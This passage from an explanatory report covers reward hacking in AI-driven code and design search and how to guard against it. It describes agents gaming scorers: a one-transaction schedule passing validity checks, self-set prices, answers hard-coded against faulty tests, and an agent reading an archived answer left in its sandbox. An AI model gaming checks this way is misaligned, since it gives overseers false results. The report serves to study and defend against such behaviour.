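If a search keeps violating a constraint despite a large penalty, Google Cloud suggests adding a sentence to the problem description that declares such solutions invalid. Gallego's sumcheck specification shows how little this can achieve. It forbade kernels from fixing configuration values in advance. The winning kernel complied by reading the number of tables at run time, but then branched on whether that number was two. Instructions may still help in other cases, but a scorer can enforce a rule only if it checks for violations.

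A small missing check allowed the transaction scheduling exploit. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026), a companion paper by the team behind the token comparison, traces the fault to a function that checks only whether a schedule is a valid reordering of the transactions it contains. Each of the three workloads has 100 transactions, but a schedule with just one transaction per workload passed because a single transaction is a valid reordering of itself. Comparing the number of scheduled transactions in each workload with 100 would have rejected it.

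Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs had found this exploit, so a short trial would probably have missed it. A sample of three of those runs would have had about a 15% chance of including it. Oved and colleagues recommend that every search record the share of the task each candidate completed, which would have made all of their reruns unnecessary. That record wouldn't have exposed the plans that set their own prices. To prevent that exploit, the scorer has to take the prices from its own copy of the network.

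Faulty tests can also encourage cheating. For nine of the problems in EvilGenie, the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several right answers. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but the scorer accepted only (20250126, 1) for one input. The agents hard-coded answers on 22% to 44% of these nine problems, compared with 0% to 2% of the others. The sample is small, but the higher rate makes sense because a program without hard-coded answers had almost no chance of passing on some of these problems.

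### Asking the model to criticise its own work

Another safeguard is to pause the search and ask the model whether the latest gain in score is real. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested this under the name "retrospection", with the model critiquing its work either at random points or after a jump in the score. On KernelBench, this lowered the rate of reward hacking by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On the contest problems of ALE-Bench, it did not consistently lower the rate, and in some settings the rate went up.

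Even the better result leaves most of the problem unsolved. The rate across all the kernel experiments was 73.8%, so a 19-point drop would still leave about 55%. The rate could also fall without the kernels getting any better, if self-critique made an agent more cautious and fewer runs improved on either measure.

Reacting to jumps in the score makes sense for an exploit like the three-transaction schedule, but a rule triggered only by a large jump would probably miss the false prices on the data-transfer task. A self-critique also adds no new measurement, so the model has to detect the problem from the code and the same scores.

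Changing the agent itself might be more effective. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive agents from a self-improving line on KernelBench tasks, which had not been used to select them. Later agents hacked the score less often, even though they had not been directly selected for that. The paper couldn't identify which changes to the agents caused this, so nobody can yet reproduce the effect deliberately.

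### Selecting for a proof

A proof can cover every input of a stated kind, so there is no need to guess which cases to hide. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to search for spacecraft controllers. In one task, a spacecraft has to dock with a target without breaking a speed limit. Each candidate consists of numbers that define a controller and numbers that define a certificate.

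The certificate is a function *V* of the spacecraft's position and velocity. It is zero when the craft is at rest at the target and positive everywhere else. If *V* shrinks to at most a fraction *ρ* of its value in every step, whatever the craft's position and velocity, then

*V*(after *n* steps) ≤ *ρ*ⁿ × *V*(at the start)

and the craft has to approach the target. Suppose *V* starts at 1, the craft counts as docked once *V* is below 0.0001, and *ρ* is 0.8 (invented figures). The craft must then dock within 42 steps, because 0.8⁴² is about 0.00009.

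The fitness is this guaranteed number of steps, and lower is better. A candidate can't improve it by doing well on a few simulated approaches. The checker runs in milliseconds and uses exact fractions for the docking task, so rounding errors can't help a candidate either. The researchers also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the result of each method's best run.

An experiment by Jain and colleagues shows why certification belongs inside the search. They used random changes instead of a language model and ranked candidates by how well they performed in simulation. Every run produced new certified designs when the search reserved half its places for certified candidates, but no run did without this rule. When they later tried to certify the 9,399 controllers from the unchecked search, they succeeded with two. A search that ignores provability may therefore produce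 programs whose properties nobody can prove.

The approach requires a lot of setup. The researchers had to choose the mathematical form of the controllers and certificates in advance, and the language models supplied only numbers, not controller code. Most software also has no property as simple as "*V* always shrinks" that captures what its users want.

A proof can also be valid without proving the right thing. In another task, turning a spacecraft to face a given direction, Jain and colleagues scored the size of the guaranteed region in degrees. They could have scored the largest value of *V* for which the guarantee holds, but then multiplying all the gains by ten would have raised the score tenfold without enlarging the region, even though every proof would still have been valid.

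The proofs also depend on the model of the spacecraft. The main docking model puts no limit on the engine's thrust, though the researchers proved further results for limited thrust. In a task that involved chasing a moving target, they calculated each one-second step with a simple approximation. A more accurate calculation changed the ranking of the best controllers, so part of the winners' lead had depended on the approximation.

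A proof doesn't rule out flaws in the experiment either. In a side study, one of the systems found an archived answer that its sandbox had left readable. The certificate for such a design can be valid, but the result would be weak evidence of how well the system searches.

### When the real test is too expensive

Some programs can be tested properly only by a simulation that takes hours or by a physical experiment, so a search has to rely on a faster proxy most of the time. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the brightness of fluorescent protein variants, then kept the model fixed while a search followed its predictions. As the search moved away from the proteins in the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

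Their system, Janus, evolves the proxy alongside the programs. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model writes several small programs that predict the result of the real test.
2. Janus fits them to the real results so far and favours those that best pick out the top candidates.
3. The chosen predictors rank new candidates, and the most promising or uncertain ones get the real test.
4. A candidate can become a parent only after passing the real test.
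5. The new results correct the predictors, and the cycle repeats.

Janus also sends some unranked candidates to the real test. Without them, a good type of program that every predictor underrated might never be tested.

On five tasks, including battery charging and network traffic control, Janus needed 59.1% fewer real tests on average to get almost all of the improvement that an ordinary search achieved. The reduction ranged from 17% to 83%, with three runs per task. When Liu and colleagues stopped the proxies from evolving, the final improvement fell by 13% on one task and 34% on another.

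None of the experiments removed the rule that only candidates evaluated with the real test can become parents, so they don't show how much the rule contributes. The rule does prevent the protein failure, in which a search kept building on candidates that scored well only on the proxy. But the "real" test in these experiments was itself a simulation, and a program can exploit its faults too. Because the test's results guide the search, it is also no longer a held-out test, so the final program still needs to be checked on one that the search didn't use.

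### What people can review

Human review can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, but a person can read very little of what a search produces. Zhao and colleagues argue that once agents write more code than any developer can review, oversight depends almost entirely on the test suite. Although Gabor and colleagues worked with short contest programs, they read only 27 of 462 cases, the ones that an automatic check or a model judge had flagged.

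Automatic checks filter poorly when there are enough candidates. Across EvilGenie's clear and unclear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of honest programs and missed about 17% of the hacks. At that false-alarm rate, a run with 10,000 honest candidates would produce about 100 false alarms. At the 4.6% rate that Gabor and colleagues cite from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models on more complicated tasks, it would produce 460.

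Reviewing only the candidates that would set a new record is more practical. When Oved and colleagues did this, they had to recheck about six programs per run of 200, and a person can read six short programs. Six patches to a library of 680,000 lines would take far longer. A careful reader would notice a compiler that consists of a 2,900-line table of stored answers, but would be very unlikely to notice a constant with a wrong last digit.

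People can also read the scorer and the task description before the search starts, when there is only one of each. Gallego's specifications contained the leaked configurations in plain English. Anyone who opened the libtiff test scripts could have seen that nearly all of them checked only the exit code. The shop's owner, reading five short descriptions of test lists, might well have asked what happens when two items cost the same.
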